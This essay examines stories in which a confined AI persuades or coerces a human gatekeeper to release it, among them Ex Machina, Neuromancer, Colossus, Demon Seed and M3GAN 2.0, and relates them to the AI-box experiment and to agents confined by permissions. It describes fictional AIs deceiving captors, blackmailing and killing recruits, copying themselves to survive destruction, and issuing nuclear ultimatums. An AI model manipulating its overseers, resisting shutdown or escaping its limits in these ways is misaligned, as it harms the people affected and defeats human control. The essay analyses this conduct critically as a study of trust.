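# Stories in which an AI persuades a human to let it go, and what they say about trust

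## The plot and its parts

In a familiar science fiction plot, humans keep an AI locked up, and it has to talk one of them into letting it out. In some versions it wants to live freely among people, while in others it offers to go away for good. Its strength is of little use while it is locked up, so the drama lies in a conversation. A person with the key or password has to decide whether to believe a prisoner that may be much cleverer than they are.

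AI researchers adopted the plot as a thought experiment, and some of them acted it out. In their role-play, called the AI-box experiment, one person plays a confined AI and tries, using only text, to persuade another person to release it. The "box" is any arrangement that limits what an artificial mind can reach, from a locked room to a computer without a network.

### Five parts and three endings

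The plot needs an AI, a confinement, a human gatekeeper, a channel between the AI and the gatekeeper, and a request for release. The AI must be unable to break out by force, or it would have no reason to ask. The gatekeeper has the power to release the AI, but need not be the person who built it or the person in charge. The channel may be a voice, a screen or a pane of glass.

Of the five, the channel causes most of the trouble. An AI that can't communicate with anyone is safe but useless. People who build one generally want its answers, so they leave a channel open, and the AI also uses it to plead for release.

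Stories of this kind usually end in release, exile or refusal. The film *Ex Machina* ends in release, when an android escapes with the help of a young man sent to test her. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* proposes exile. In this report, a negotiated exile is an agreement under which the artificial mind leaves human society and is left alone in return. Refusal means that the gatekeeper does not let the AI out. It makes for a short story, which may be why writers tend to put it in the middle of a plot rather than at the end.

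These endings require the gatekeeper to trust the prisoner to different degrees. To release it on a promise of good conduct, he has to think that it will behave well with people in reach. To agree to exile, he need only think that it will stay away. He can refuse without trusting it, but he then loses whatever it could have given. Release and exile both face what economists and political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it has what it wants. The prisoner has every reason to make a promise before it is let out but may have no reason to keep it afterwards. Both sides can see this in advance, so an honest prisoner may fare no better than a lying one.

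### "The Fisherman and the Jinni"

The plot is far older than any thinking machine. "The Fisherman and the Jinni" comes from the *Thousand and One Nights*, an Arabic story collection. Kyounghye Kwon, in *The Thousand and One Nights*, an introduction to a selection from it, dates the collection's oldest physical fragment to 879 CE and its first European translation, Antoine Galland's into French, to 1704. The collection grew over centuries, so this tale may be younger than the fragment. The tale has every part of the plot, except that the jinni is a spirit rather than something people made.

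The fisherman's tale in Richard Burton's English translation, *The Book of The Thousand Nights And A Night*, begins with a poor old man who casts his net only four times a day. He hauls up a dead donkey, then a jar of sand and mud, then broken pots and glass. The fourth cast brings in a copper jar whose lead cap bears the seal of King Solomon. He expects to sell it for ten gold dinars in the market, but he also wants to know what is inside, so he works the lead loose with a knife. Smoke pours out and thickens into a gigantic jinni, who tells the fisherman that he is about to die and may choose how.

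The jinni explains that he rebelled against Solomon, who shut him in the jar and had it thrown into the sea. For the first hundred years he vowed to make whoever freed him rich for ever. For the next hundred he vowed to open the hoards of the earth to his rescuer, and for some centuries after that to grant three wishes. When still nobody came, he vowed in his rage to kill whoever let him out, and the fisherman freed him after this last vow. The fisherman protests that he has done the jinni a kindness, and the jinni answers that this is why he must die.

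Up to this point in the story, no persuasion has taken place. The jinni made his most generous offers at the bottom of the sea, where no one could hear them, and the fisherman opened the jar out of greed and curiosity. He did not know that anyone was inside or which of the jinni's promises now applied.

The fisherman invokes the holy name engraved on Solomon's seal to make the jinni agree to answer a question truthfully. He asks how such a huge body could ever have fitted into a jar too small for its hand, and says he will not believe it until he sees it. The jinni turns back to smoke and goes in, and the fisherman saves himself by clapping the cap on. Burton insists in a footnote that the jinni is no fool and enters because the holy name has bound him, though many retellings treat the scene as a joke about vanity.

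The plot proper begins only now. The confined mind is the jinni, who tries to get out, but the seal holds him. The gatekeeper is the fisherman, who is walking towards the water with the jar under his arm. They can hear each other through the metal, and the jinni asks him to open the jar. The jinni first claims he was only joking, then lowers his voice and humbly promises to do the fisherman good. The fisherman calls him a liar and says he will build a house on the shore to warn off anyone else who might fish the jar up.

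The fisherman has good grounds for this, but the jinni has a grievance too. In *The Story of the Fisherman*, Hivemind's reprint of Edward William Lane's translation, the fisherman admits, "I have betrayed thee." Each has now used the other's belief against him, and any bargain they make will have to come after that.

The fisherman defends his refusal with another story. The physician Duban cures King Yunan of leprosy by hiding a drug in the handle of a polo mallet, so that it soaks in through the king's sweating palm. An envious minister points out that a man who can heal through something held in the hand can also kill that way. The king resists for a while and then has Duban beheaded. Duban leaves him a book with poisoned pages, and the king dies after licking his finger to turn them. The fisherman says that the jinni, like the king, would not spare a benefactor and so deserves no mercy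 now.

The story is an odd choice for the fisherman, because by the time he tells it he is in King Yunan's position. He now holds the power of life and death over a being who is begging him for mercy and whose abilities he does not understand. The minister in the story argues, as any gatekeeper would, that whatever is powerful enough to help is powerful enough to harm. That is true, but it is not evidence of what the powerful party intends. The king acted on the argument and killed a man who had meant him well.

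The further tales inside this one support both trust and suspicion. Before he gives way, Yunan tells of another king, who killed his own falcon for knocking a cup out of his reach three times, then looked up and saw that the cup held vipers' venom. The minister answers with the tale of a prince who took pity on a girl weeping at the roadside, then found that she was an ogress bringing him home to feed to her young. Both men misjudged by relying on what they saw, and neither tale contains any advice on how to tell a protector from a predator beforehand.

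The fisherman finally gives way. The jinni, still in the jar, calls this a noble occasion for generosity and offers a covenant that he will never hurt the fisherman and will see that he is never in want. The fisherman accepts, makes the jinni swear by God, and takes off the cap. The jinni immediately kicks the jar into the sea. The fisherman wets himself in fear, because he cannot use the trick with the jar again and the oath is now his only protection. He reminds the jinni that God will ask whether he kept his covenant. The jinni laughs and tells him to follow, and the old man does so at a safe distance. They come to a mountain lake that holds fish of four colours. The jinni tells him to sell some to the sultan, apologises that after eighteen hundred years in the sea he can think of no better way to reward him, stamps on the ground and vanishes into it. The sultan pays four hundred dinars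 for the first catch.

The tale contains a refusal and then a release, and it ends with a departure that looks like exile, although exile was not part of the bargain. The jinni most likely keeps his promise because of how the oath is worded. Although he could crush the fisherman, he swears before God, a third party whom both of them fear and who is supposed to punish whichever of them breaks the oath. This is one standard remedy for a commitment problem, and the fisherman has some evidence that it will work on this jinni, since Solomon's seal held him and the holy name made him tremble. The evidence is weak, because a jinni who once defied God's prophet to his face might well swear falsely. The fisherman seems to realize this, since he wets himself in fear.

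### Stories in which nobody is persuaded

Some of the most famous dangerous machines in fiction fall outside this plot. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is a military computer system that becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. It already controls the weapons, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs the spacecraft from the start and kills most of the crew after concluding that their willingness to shut it down endangers the mission. When the surviving astronaut asks HAL to open the door and let him back into the ship, it refuses. HAL later pleads with him as he disconnects it, but it is asking to stay switched on, not to be let go.

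The fisherman's first opening of the jar belongs with these stories because it let a disaster loose without anyone having argued for it. Escapes that involve persuasion call for different precautions. The sensible precaution with Skynet would have been to keep the weapons out of its reach. But a strong lock is not enough to hold a prisoner who talks, because the prisoner can try to persuade the person with the key.

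### Reliance, trust and faith

Everyday English uses "trust" for several things that this plot tends to separate. Reliance is acting on the expectation that someone or something will behave in a certain way. The fisherman relies on the lead cap to stay in place. If it had come loose, he would have been in serious trouble, but a piece of lead has no obligations to him. Trust is reliance on another's goodwill or sense of obligation, and it can be betrayed and not merely disappointed, a contrast that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Annette Baier. The encyclopedia also says that someone who monitors and constrains another person may rely on that person but does not trust them. A gatekeeper who keeps the box shut is therefore relying on the box, and he begins to trust the prisoner only when he opens it or at least loosens a restriction.

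Faith is commitment to a person or claim without waiting for more evidence. It need not be religious or blind. The fisherman throws his net a fourth time, in God's name, after three worthless hauls. Later he walks into the wilderness behind a giant who tried to kill him that same day. He has some reason to go, and he goes without waiting for a better one.

It is hard to say whether the fisherman trusted the jinni or only relied on him when he opened the jar a second time. If the jinni keeps his oath out of a sense of obligation, the fisherman trusted him and was right to. If he keeps it only because he is afraid of God, the fisherman relied on that fear, much as he had relied on the lead seal to hold the jinni in the jar. The fisherman gets the coloured fish in either case, so the outcome doesn't show which it was.

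### Real systems

The real machines closest to the talking prisoner are language models, which are AI systems trained in two stages to produce text. In pretraining, the model practises predicting what comes next in a large body of writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. That writing can include stories about machines that ask to be let out. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer its developers prefer.

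A language model that can only converse is in roughly the same position as the jinni in the jar, because it can affect the world only through the person reading its words. An agent is a language model that can also act through tools such as a browser or a command line. It is confined largely by permissions, which determine the files it may open and the networks it can reach. If those permissions are loose or flawed, an agent can get out without persuading anyone.

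## Winning the gatekeeper's sympathy

The fisherman opened the jar the second time because the jinni swore an oath and promised him a comfortable old age. He didn't have to like the jinni to agree. Many later gatekeepers open the box because they have come to care about the prisoner, so keeping it locked up seems cruel.

Alex Garland's 2014 film *Ex Machina* is probably the best-known modern version. Caleb, a young programmer at a search engine company, wins a staff competition to spend a week with its founder, Nathan, on a remote mountain estate. Nathan has built an android called Ava, whom he keeps behind glass in an underground apartment, and he asks Caleb to give her a version of the Turing test. In the standard test, a person converses with a hidden machine and has to tell whether it is human. Caleb can see that Ava is a machine, so the test is whether he will come to think she is conscious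 anyway.

### How Nathan chose Caleb

During the week, Caleb works out that the competition was a sham, since nobody would pick an examiner by lottery. Nathan admits it, then flatters Caleb by falsely claiming that he wanted the most talented programmer in the company. On the last evening, Caleb guesses that Nathan picked him by his internet searches. Nathan agrees that they showed a good kid with a moral compass, no family and no girlfriend. Caleb then asks whether Nathan designed Ava's face from his taste in pornography, and Nathan doesn't deny it.

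Nathan's experiment would have failed with most people. *Old Answers to New Questions* (Roess, 2016), a review of the film in a psychology journal, compares the experiment to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Psychologists have found that some players, but not all, will cooperate against their own interest once they feel empathy for the other player. Nathan needed someone like that, and he could use the search records of all his employees to find one.

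Nathan gives Caleb, the man he chose, very little power. Caleb's keycard opens only a few doors and doesn't activate the telephone. He becomes a real gatekeeper only by stealing Nathan's card, which he can do because Nathan drinks himself unconscious.

### Six conversations through glass

At their first meeting, Ava tells Caleb that she has never met anyone except Nathan, and asks whether he will come back tomorrow. That night he finds that the television in his bedroom shows live video of her room, and he watches her draw.

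In the second session of *Ex Machina*, Ava asks Caleb whether he wants to be her friend. She points out that he studies her answers but tells her nothing about himself, and says a friendship can't work that way. The complaint is fair, so he starts talking. Within minutes she knows that he is single and that at fifteen he was in the car crash that killed his parents. Then the power fails and the cameras go dead. Ava's manner changes at once, and she tells Caleb that Nathan is not his friend and that he should believe nothing Nathan says. When the power returns, she is talking blandly about books, as if they had been discussing them all along. Over dinner, Nathan asks Caleb what happened during the outage, and Caleb tells him that nothing happened.

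That lie probably helps Ava more than anything she has said so far. Caleb now shares a secret with her and has lied to Nathan, her jailer, to protect it. He can't ask Nathan about the warning without admitting that he hid it, and he has nobody else in the house to ask.

For the third session, Ava puts on a dress and a wig to cover her machinery. She wants Caleb to take her on a date to a busy traffic intersection, where she can watch people. She asks if he is attracted to her and says she can already tell from tiny movements of his face. Caleb becomes suspicious of Nathan rather than Ava, and asks whether he programmed her to flirt as a distraction, like a magician's assistant. Nathan says he didn't, and that she has a crush on Caleb because he is the first man she has met apart from Nathan. Neither man mentions that she might be flirting to get out.

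In the fourth session Caleb admits to Ava that he is there to test her, and tells her about Mary, a scientist in a philosopher's thought experiment. Mary has learned every fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room, but she finds out what seeing colour is like only when she walks out. Caleb explains that the computer is Mary in the room and the human mind is Mary outside it. Ava has never been outdoors. The Story Department's *Ex Machina’s Secrets Show Garland’s Directing Genius* treats this as the film's most powerful moment, because Ava realises that the story is about her and her face shows that she dislikes it. During the next power cut she reveals that she causes the cuts herself, by sending current back through the plates that charge her batteries.

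Before the fifth session, Caleb watches on the silent television feed as Nathan tears up one of Ava's drawings. When the session begins, Ava says she will test Caleb today. She asks whether he is a good person, what will happen to her if she fails his test, and whether anyone tests him and might switch him off. He has no good answer. She shows him the torn drawing, which turns out to be a portrait of him, and during another power cut she says she wants to be with him.

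Caleb acts when Nathan mentions that he will download Ava's mind and add new routines for the next model in the series, erasing her memories. Caleb sees this as killing her. He gets Nathan drunk, takes his card and changes the security system so that the doors will open during a power cut instead of sealing. He also looks through Nathan's videos of earlier androids, whose bodies are in the bedroom cupboards. In the videos, one of them, Jade, beats her arms to pieces against the glass. Kyoko, Nathan's silent servant, peels away her skin to show Caleb that she is an android too, and Caleb is so shaken that he cuts open his own arm to check what is inside.

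Caleb tells Ava the escape plan at their sixth session, again during a power cut, but by now Nathan has hidden a battery-powered camera in her room. That evening Nathan explains that the real test was whether Ava, "a rat in a maze", could use Caleb as her one way out. This required self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy, and Nathan considers her success proof of intelligence. He believes he has stopped the escape in time, but Caleb tells him that he reprogrammed the doors the night before.

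Ava walks out. Nathan breaks off her forearm with a metal bar, Kyoko stabs him in the back, and Ava kills him with the same knife. She finds Caleb and asks him to stay where he is, and he does. She repairs herself with parts from the earlier androids and covers her body in their skin. Then she walks past Caleb, who is shouting behind a locked door, and takes the helicopter that was coming for him. The last shot of her is at a busy intersection.

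### What Caleb had to go on

Caleb had good evidence about Ava's situation, and most of it didn't depend on her word. Nathan himself told him about the wipe, and the videos and the bodies showed what had happened to the others. Ava was also right that Nathan lied.

All of Caleb's evidence about Ava's feelings for him came from Ava herself. Her behaviour should have made him more confident that she was fond of him only if she was more likely to act that way out of affection than out of pretence. A prisoner who feared being wiped would dress up for him, draw his portrait and beg for his help if she loved him, but she would also do so if she felt nothing for him and was good enough at pretending. Ava could read Caleb's reactions in his face and adjust her performance to them. Her behaviour was therefore about equally likely either way, which left Caleb with whatever he had believed beforehand,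 or with what he hoped.

The secrecy made this harder for Caleb to see. People tend to speak more honestly when no one else is listening, so he had some reason to believe what Ava told him during the power cuts. But Ava caused the power cuts herself, and she still had a reason to deceive Caleb because she needed his help to escape.

Signs of intelligence didn't help either. Early in the week, Caleb compared Ava to a chess computer. Playing against one shows whether it makes good moves, but not whether it knows what chess is. When Ava teased him with his own words, he began to think she did understand, because the joke required her to be aware of her own mind and his. He was probably right, but she would need the same awareness to deceive him, so stronger evidence that she had a mind was also stronger evidence that she could fool him. Nathan eventually made a similar point. Caleb had been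 asking whether her emotions were real or simulated, and Nathan suggested a third possibility, that she was capable of real feelings and was only pretending to like him.

Caleb, in Ex Machina, can see and hear Ava over several days, while the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment has only text, but this doesn't help him tell whether she likes him. As long as she needs him, she has reason to be kind to him either way. He could learn something from how she treats him once she is free and no longer needs him, but by then it would be too late to change his mind about helping her. Even her leaving without him doesn't show that she disliked him, since she may have liked him but not trusted him.

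### A warning or a prison break

Many viewers take the film as a warning about manipulation. Bright Lights Film Journal extends Caleb's chess comparison to the ending. A chess program sets traps and plans several moves ahead, so Ava's victory may show only that she is the better player. The review describes her as hard to sympathise with because she shows no pain when she loses her arm and doesn't react to Caleb's cries.

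Garland cut a scene that would have strengthened this reading. Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* reports that the published screenplay keeps a more opaque ending, in which we briefly see and hear the helicopter pilot as Ava does. Tracking marks flutter around his face, and we hear pulses of low noise instead of his words. The scene would have made Ava very strange, though not necessarily hostile.

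The warning is an incomplete account of what Ava did to Caleb, because she lied to him very little. Nathan was deceiving him, and her life, or at least her memory, really was in danger. She did want to go to a traffic intersection, since she goes to one once she is free. Her affection is the only important thing she may have invented. The chess comparison also doesn't explain why Ava smiles on her way out of the house, when there is no one left to persuade and a smile serves no strategic purpose. Bleeding Cool reports that Garland has discussed a facial expression near the end as a possible clue to whether she is conscious. Even if it is, it doesn't show how she felt about Caleb.

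Garland told Awards Daily that Ava was the hero of the film, and that the others had given her reason not to trust or rely on them fully. He doesn't see the film as a warning about her. When an interviewer suggested that she was a femme fatale, the seductress who ruins men in crime films, he answered that he had made "a prison break movie", according to Emblidge, in *‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland Wants You To Stop Calling Him an Auteur*. He sees the story from Ava's position, where Nathan is her jailer and Caleb is the jailer's friend. Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, doesn't think she is a villain either, and in SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending* he agrees that she acts to survive.

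Feminist critics make the case against Caleb in more detail. Katie Jones, in *Bluebeardean Futures in Alex Garland’s Ex Machina (2015)*, reads the film as a version of the Bluebeard tale, in which a bride opens a forbidden room and finds the bodies of her husband's earlier wives. Caleb plays the bride, since he opens Nathan's cupboards, but Jones argues that he is also becoming another Bluebeard. He enjoys watching Ava on his bedroom television, but only by putting her captivity out of his mind. Her shyness and her wish to be looked at may be a performance of the femininity that men like him respond to. A woman who has to please a man to get out of a locked room owes him little honesty about how much she likes him, and Caleb's plan did assume that he and Ava would leave together.

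None of this explains the locked door very well. When Ava leaves Caleb behind, Nathan is already dead, and Caleb has done what she asked. Distrust is a much better reason for going without him than for leaving him to starve, if that is what happens. Her defenders could answer that he is the only living person who knows what she is and could send people after her. They could add that Caleb had meant to leave Nathan shut in the same house, which Bright Lights presumes would have killed him. Ava says nothing about it in the film.

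Roess thinks the ending doesn't make sense even within the story, because an agent as capable as Ava wouldn't abandon her only ally. In computer simulations of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, players who return favours and sometimes forgive tend to beat those who exploit everyone. But those results depend on the players meeting again, and Ava can make sure she never sees Caleb again, so the argument does little to show that she made a mistake. Roess is more convincing about how Ava became deceitful. When Jade asked Nathan directly why he wouldn't let her out, he kept her locked in. He set a test that only a deceiver could pass, so whatever passed it was likely to be good at deceit.

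Jones has doubts about the liberation too. Ava leaves in a white dress, looking like the young woman Nathan designed, while the other androids remain in their cupboards. Jones argues that the film, by turning her into a femme fatale at the last moment, revives the old fear of what women will do if men stop controlling them.

Ava manipulated Caleb, but she was also entitled to leave, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to. Caleb's mistake was to treat her right to leave as evidence of how she would behave once free. People make the same inference about human prisoners, but they know a good deal about how freed humans behave, while Caleb had no earlier case of a freed android to go on.

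### Maeve and the technicians

The first season of the television series *Westworld* (2016) shows that a prisoner can be sincere and still carry out somebody else's plan. Westworld is a theme park where rich guests do as they like to androids called hosts. Maeve, a host who runs a brothel there, starts to remember an earlier role as a mother, in which a guest murdered her daughter. She finds that she can wake up in the workshops where technicians repair dead hosts, and she gets herself killed repeatedly to return there.

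Two technicians, Felix and Sylvester, have the power to help Maeve or wipe her. Sylvester cooperates mainly out of fear. Felix is more like Caleb. He is a junior repairman who has been teaching himself to program by trying to revive a mechanical bird, and Maeve is the first host to take an interest in him. He answers her questions, shows her round the building and raises her intelligence to its maximum when she asks. When Sylvester presses him to shut her down for good, he can't bring himself to do it. Later she tells him he makes a terrible human being and says she means it as a compliment.

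In the last episode, Bernard, a senior programmer, reads her code and tells her that someone has written the escape for her. The script includes gathering allies and heading for the train to the mainland, as she has been doing. She refuses to believe him and breaks the tablet he is reading from.

Felix may have been right about Maeve's feelings. She wanted to get out, and she seems to have become fond of him. But he had also been helping with a plan neither of them knew about, so studying her more closely wouldn't have revealed it. A gatekeeper who asks only whether the prisoner means what it says can miss that someone else decided what it would want. Nathan plays a similar role in Ava's escape, although he leaves the method to her. Garland told SlashFilm that Nathan had set himself the task of building machines until one of them outsmarted him.

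At the end of the season, Maeve gets off the train to look for her daughter. Viewers often take this as her first free choice, because it departs from the script Bernard read out. But the park's writers also assigned her the daughter, and Maeve knows this when she turns back.

### "Plaything"

In "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the series *Black Mirror*, digital creatures win their keeper's sympathy without having to argue for their freedom. In 1994 Cameron, a shy reviewer for a computer games magazine, sees a new program full of small yellow creatures called Thronglets, which hatch, multiply and need someone to feed, wash and amuse them. Their designer insists that they are alive and that the program is not a game. Cameron steals a copy and looks after them at home, and after taking LSD he believes he can understand their singing.

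While Cameron is out, a drug dealer staying in his flat finds the creatures and kills them for fun. Cameron comes home and kills the dealer. He then spends decades supplying the Thronglets with more computing power and even has a socket put in his head to connect with them. In 2034, under arrest for the old murder, he asks for pen and paper, draws a pattern and holds it up to the camera in the interview room. The pattern lets the Thronglets into the state's central computer, and they send a signal through every device in reach. Cameron has promised that the signal will end human conflict. People collapse, and the episode ends before anyone gets up.

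In 1994, Cameron was right that the creatures needed protection, because a bored man could slaughter them from a keyboard. By 2034 they can bring down a whole population, largely because of the equipment he gave them, yet he still thinks of himself as their protector. People who care for something for a long time become attached to it and can easily fail to notice when it no longer needs protecting.

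In all three plots someone treats the prisoner as a thing. Nathan does it to Ava, the dealer to the Thronglets, and the guests to Maeve for entertainment. The cruelty shifts the gatekeeper's attention from whether the prisoner is safe to release, which is hard to know, to whether he can go on taking part, which a decent person can answer straight away. But the cruelty is evidence about Nathan and the dealer, not about what Ava and the Thronglets will do later. Caleb takes Ava's mistreatment as proof of good intentions, which reverses the mistake King Yunan's minister makes in the fisherman's tale when he treats the physician's power as proof of bad ones.

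The gatekeepers are also isolated. Caleb has signed an agreement that forbids him to tell anyone about the project, and Cameron has hardly anyone to tell. Isolation removes the people most likely to suggest something short of release. Caleb, for example, thinks wiping Ava's memory would amount to killing her, but he never asks Nathan to keep a copy. Isolation can't be the whole explanation, though, because some real users have taken a chatbot's side with friends and family close at hand.

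## Offers and threats

Caleb and Cameron let the AI out partly for its own sake. Other gatekeepers dislike or fear the AI but help it because it has something they need or can do something they dread. The fullest example is William Gibson's crime novel *Neuromancer* (1984), in which an AI called Wintermute hires a gang to free it. Wintermute tells Case, a hacker in the gang, that it is helping him because they need each other, and Case swears at it but keeps working for it.

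### Wintermute's recruits

Wintermute belongs to the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich family who take turns being frozen in a villa at the tip of a space station. It is one half of a larger mind that the family planned, and it has a built-in need to merge with the other half, Neuromancer.

The merger is illegal. An international police force, the Turing Registry, enforces strict limits on AI, and helping an AI to grow is a crime. The hardware also prevents the merger unless someone speaks a password to a jewelled mechanical head in the villa just as a hacker breaks through the defences around the family's computers. Wintermute explains to Case that it is wired not to know the password, and that it still couldn't know it even if he found it out and told it.

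The designers presumably wanted Wintermute's freedom to depend on a human decision. It does, but Wintermute can still choose the human and work on him for as long as it likes. It has manipulated people before, to get past an old-fashioned mechanical lock in the villa that it can't open because it has no hands. Some twenty years before the story, it saw somebody lose the key, induced an eight-year-old boy to leave it in a drawer, and killed him so that nobody else would find it.

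Each recruit gets different terms. A former employer punished Case for stealing by damaging his nervous system, so he can no longer connect his mind to computer networks. Armitage, the ex-soldier who fronts for Wintermute, pays a clinic to repair him. Case then learns that sacs of poison attached to his blood vessels will eventually dissolve and cripple him again unless he finishes the job and receives the antidote. In *Neuromancer Part 2*, a set of university teaching notes, Taciuch calls this blackmail. When Case asks Molly, the gang's hired fighter, what hold Armitage has on her, she says it is professional pride.

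Armitage gets the worst bargain. He is really Colonel Corto, the sole survivor of a disastrous mission, and Wintermute built the Armitage personality on top of his broken mind. When that personality collapses, Wintermute kills him. Peter Riviera, an illusionist, has the charm to get the gang into the villa, but he takes sexual pleasure in betraying people and betrays his colleagues. The gang also steals a recording of a dead hacker's personality, which asks to be erased and apparently is. The clinic's owner does best. The technique for repairing Case gives him seven basic patents, which bring him control of three medical research groups. So much money flowing to a back-street surgeon also puts the police on Wintermute's trail.

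Wintermute doesn't need the people it recruits to like it. Ava in *Ex Machina* could not have persuaded Caleb to help her if he had hated her, but Wintermute finds hatred useful. It tells Case that he will have to hate somebody before the job is over, and suggests the Tessier-Ashpools. Molly suspects that it wants her to hate Riviera so that she will be keen to go in after him.

### Pacts with demons

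The Turing police catch Case in his hotel room and charge him with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". One of the agents, Michele, tells him that "for thousands of years men dreamed of pacts with demons", and that such pacts have only now become possible. She asks what he is getting in return for helping the AI free itself and grow. She says she will shoot him unless he comes to Geneva to testify at its trial.

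The comparison is apt in that the demon offers something definite and valuable, while the human has only a vague idea of what he is giving in return. It fits less well in that the man who signs in the usual legend loses his own soul, whereas most of the risk in Case's deal falls on people who never agreed to it. This is Michele's real complaint when she tells him he has no care for his species. Case also didn't seek out the deal. Wintermute's agent had him poisoned, so part of what he is offered is not being crippled a second time. Michele's own offer isn't much more principled. Case gets dressed to go with her because she can kill him, just as he works for Wintermute under threat. Wintermute acts first, killing her and the other two agents with a robot aircraft and a robot gardener.

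Neuromancer, the other half, wants to prevent the merger and makes a rival offer. It traps Case in a simulated world with Linda Lee, his murdered girlfriend, and invites him to stay. It says that if she is a ghost, she doesn't know it, and he won't either. Case gives her his jacket because it gets cold, and walks away. Neuromancer also tells him that to call up a demon you must learn its name. The word in Gibson's novel frees the AI, whereas the holy name in the fisherman's tale held the jinni to his word.

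Lady 3Jane, the only member of the family awake in the villa, knows the word. Case gets her attention by describing the simulated beach, which she recognises as a place where her mother once camped. He and Molly then press her until she says the word.

Case gains a working nervous system, a cure for the poison and his pay, though he had no guarantee of any of it. Wintermute had told him that it would cease to exist once the merger happened, so he was relying on an unknown successor to honour its debt, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. In return he gives up something that belongs to everybody else, the limit on how powerful an AI may become. Nobody can restore that limit afterwards, because the merged mind now extends through the whole network. The new mind does no great harm in the remaining pages. It has been going through old recordings and has found a signal from Alpha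 Centauri. Michele's fears may have been exaggerated, but Case could not have known that when he did the job.

### A dangerous machine against a worse one

In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the human has a more respectable reason for letting the machine out. M3GAN is an android who turned murderous in an earlier film. Two years later, her creator, Gemma, is campaigning for AI regulation when an army colonel tells her that AMELIA, a military android built with copied M3GAN technology, has escaped from its handlers. M3GAN then reveals that a backup of her has been running in Gemma's smart home. She offers to help stop AMELIA if Gemma gives her a body.

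Gemma handles this better than most gatekeepers. She puts M3GAN into a harmless toy robot until M3GAN can prove herself. Even without a proper body, M3GAN breaks into a billionaire's servers and discovers that AMELIA has killed him to get at his company's systems. She then leads everyone to an underground bunker that she has secretly built and stocked for them. This is generous, but it also shows how little the house had confined her. M3GAN apologises to Gemma's niece for her past behaviour, and Gemma's team builds her a proper body.

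Gemma gains an ally strong enough to fight AMELIA, but gives up the protection of keeping M3GAN in a toy robot. Giving M3GAN a new body looks reversible because it contains a device that can destroy it with an electromagnetic pulse. At the climax, M3GAN grapples with AMELIA, and Gemma sets off the device, destroying them both. But M3GAN has left another copy of herself on Gemma's computer, so destroying the body didn't undo her freedom to copy herself. The film treats the surviving copy as good news, although nobody asked Gemma about it.

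The worse enemy, AMELIA, turns out to be a drone operated remotely by Christian, Gemma's partner in the regulation campaign. He staged her rebellion to frighten world leaders into driving AI out of the economy, and his fake emergency leads Gemma to rearm a real AI. M3GAN wasn't lying about the danger, since she was fooled too. AMELIA becomes self-aware only near the end, after heavy damage and a restart. When Gemma agreed to build M3GAN a body, the threat was a man with a lethal drone, and the obvious way to stop him was to find out who he was.

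### A request becomes an ultimatum

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the machine threatens violence of its own instead of warning about someone else's. The United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons and seals it, with its own reactor, inside a mountain to keep people out. Colossus can already destroy cities, so it is hardly a prisoner, but after announcing that a Soviet computer called Guardian exists, it has to ask for a connection to it.

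The President agrees, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and the Soviets agree too. The two computers begin with simple arithmetic, which amuses everyone, but soon move on to mathematics that no human can follow, in a protocol no human can read. The two governments then cut the line.

Until this point the humans have been able to disconnect the two computers, and they have done so. Colossus and Guardian demand the line back. When the governments refuse, Colossus launches a missile at a Siberian oil field and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The humans hurriedly reconnect the computers, and Colossus shoots down the missile bound for Texas, but the other missile destroys the oil field and a nearby town.

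The humans save the air base by giving in, but they lose any prospect of refusing the next demand, since Colossus now knows that a launch will get it what it wants. When they later try to disarm the missiles in secret, Colossus detonates two of them and kills thousands of people as a lesson. The connection allowed the two computers to merge, but the mistake that nobody could undo was giving Colossus weapons and leaving no means of switching it off. Colossus already had the missiles before it was connected, and could have issued the same ultimatum if the President had refused the connection in the first place.

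### The scientist who said no

In *Demon Seed* (1977), the supercomputer Proteus IV finds a treatment for leukaemia within days of going online, but its owners would rather it worked on mining the ocean floor. Proteus asks its designer, Alex Harris, for a terminal through which it can study human beings, and Harris refuses. Proteus then asks, "When are you going to let me out of this box?" (quoted on the film blog Cinematic Catharsis, 2017). Harris laughs off the question and shuts down the communications link.

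According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Demon Seed*, Harris's side shuts down all the terminals except one they have overlooked, in the automated house where his estranged wife, Susan, lives. Proteus, the AI, takes over the house's locks, shutters and one-armed robot, imprisons her, and tells her she is to bear its child.

Refusing is normally the easiest decision to reverse, because a gatekeeper who says no can say yes later. In the meantime, he goes without whatever the machine would have done for him. Harris, however, gets neither the benefits of a deal nor the safety of a refusal, because Proteus uses a forgotten terminal to harm Susan. This doesn't show that he should have agreed, since a machine that would do this with one terminal was not a good candidate for another. When Harris heard that Proteus wanted a terminal, he should have found out how many it already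 had.

Proteus can force Susan physically, but it also wants her to love the child, so it tries to persuade her. Pynadath (2008), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous series on villainous computers, points out the game theory involved. A threat is credible if the listener has reason to think the speaker will carry it out. Proteus ignores Susan's threat to kill herself because it doesn't believe she would do it. Susan believes Proteus because it has carried out its earlier threats. It then threatens to kill Amy, a young girl who visits the house, and shows Susan a simulation of Amy's death realistic enough to frighten her into giving way. Pynadath counts this as one of Proteus's subtler methods. It also took little effort, since Susan already believed its threats.

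Proteus destroys itself when its owners come to shut it down, but the child survives. She looks like the daughter Susan and Harris lost, and she speaks in Proteus's voice.

### "Release me or something worse happens"

M3GAN and Colossus both give their gatekeepers the argument that refusing release will lead to something worse. The argument isn't a trick in itself. People accept it whenever they take a dangerous medicine for a more dangerous disease, and it is sound if the facts are right. Suppose that L is the harm the worse enemy would do, and that its chance of doing it is *a* if the machine stays confined and *b* if the gatekeeper lets it out. Suppose too that the released machine has a chance *h* of doing harm H itself. Release is then the better choice if

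(*a* − *b*) × L > *h* × H.

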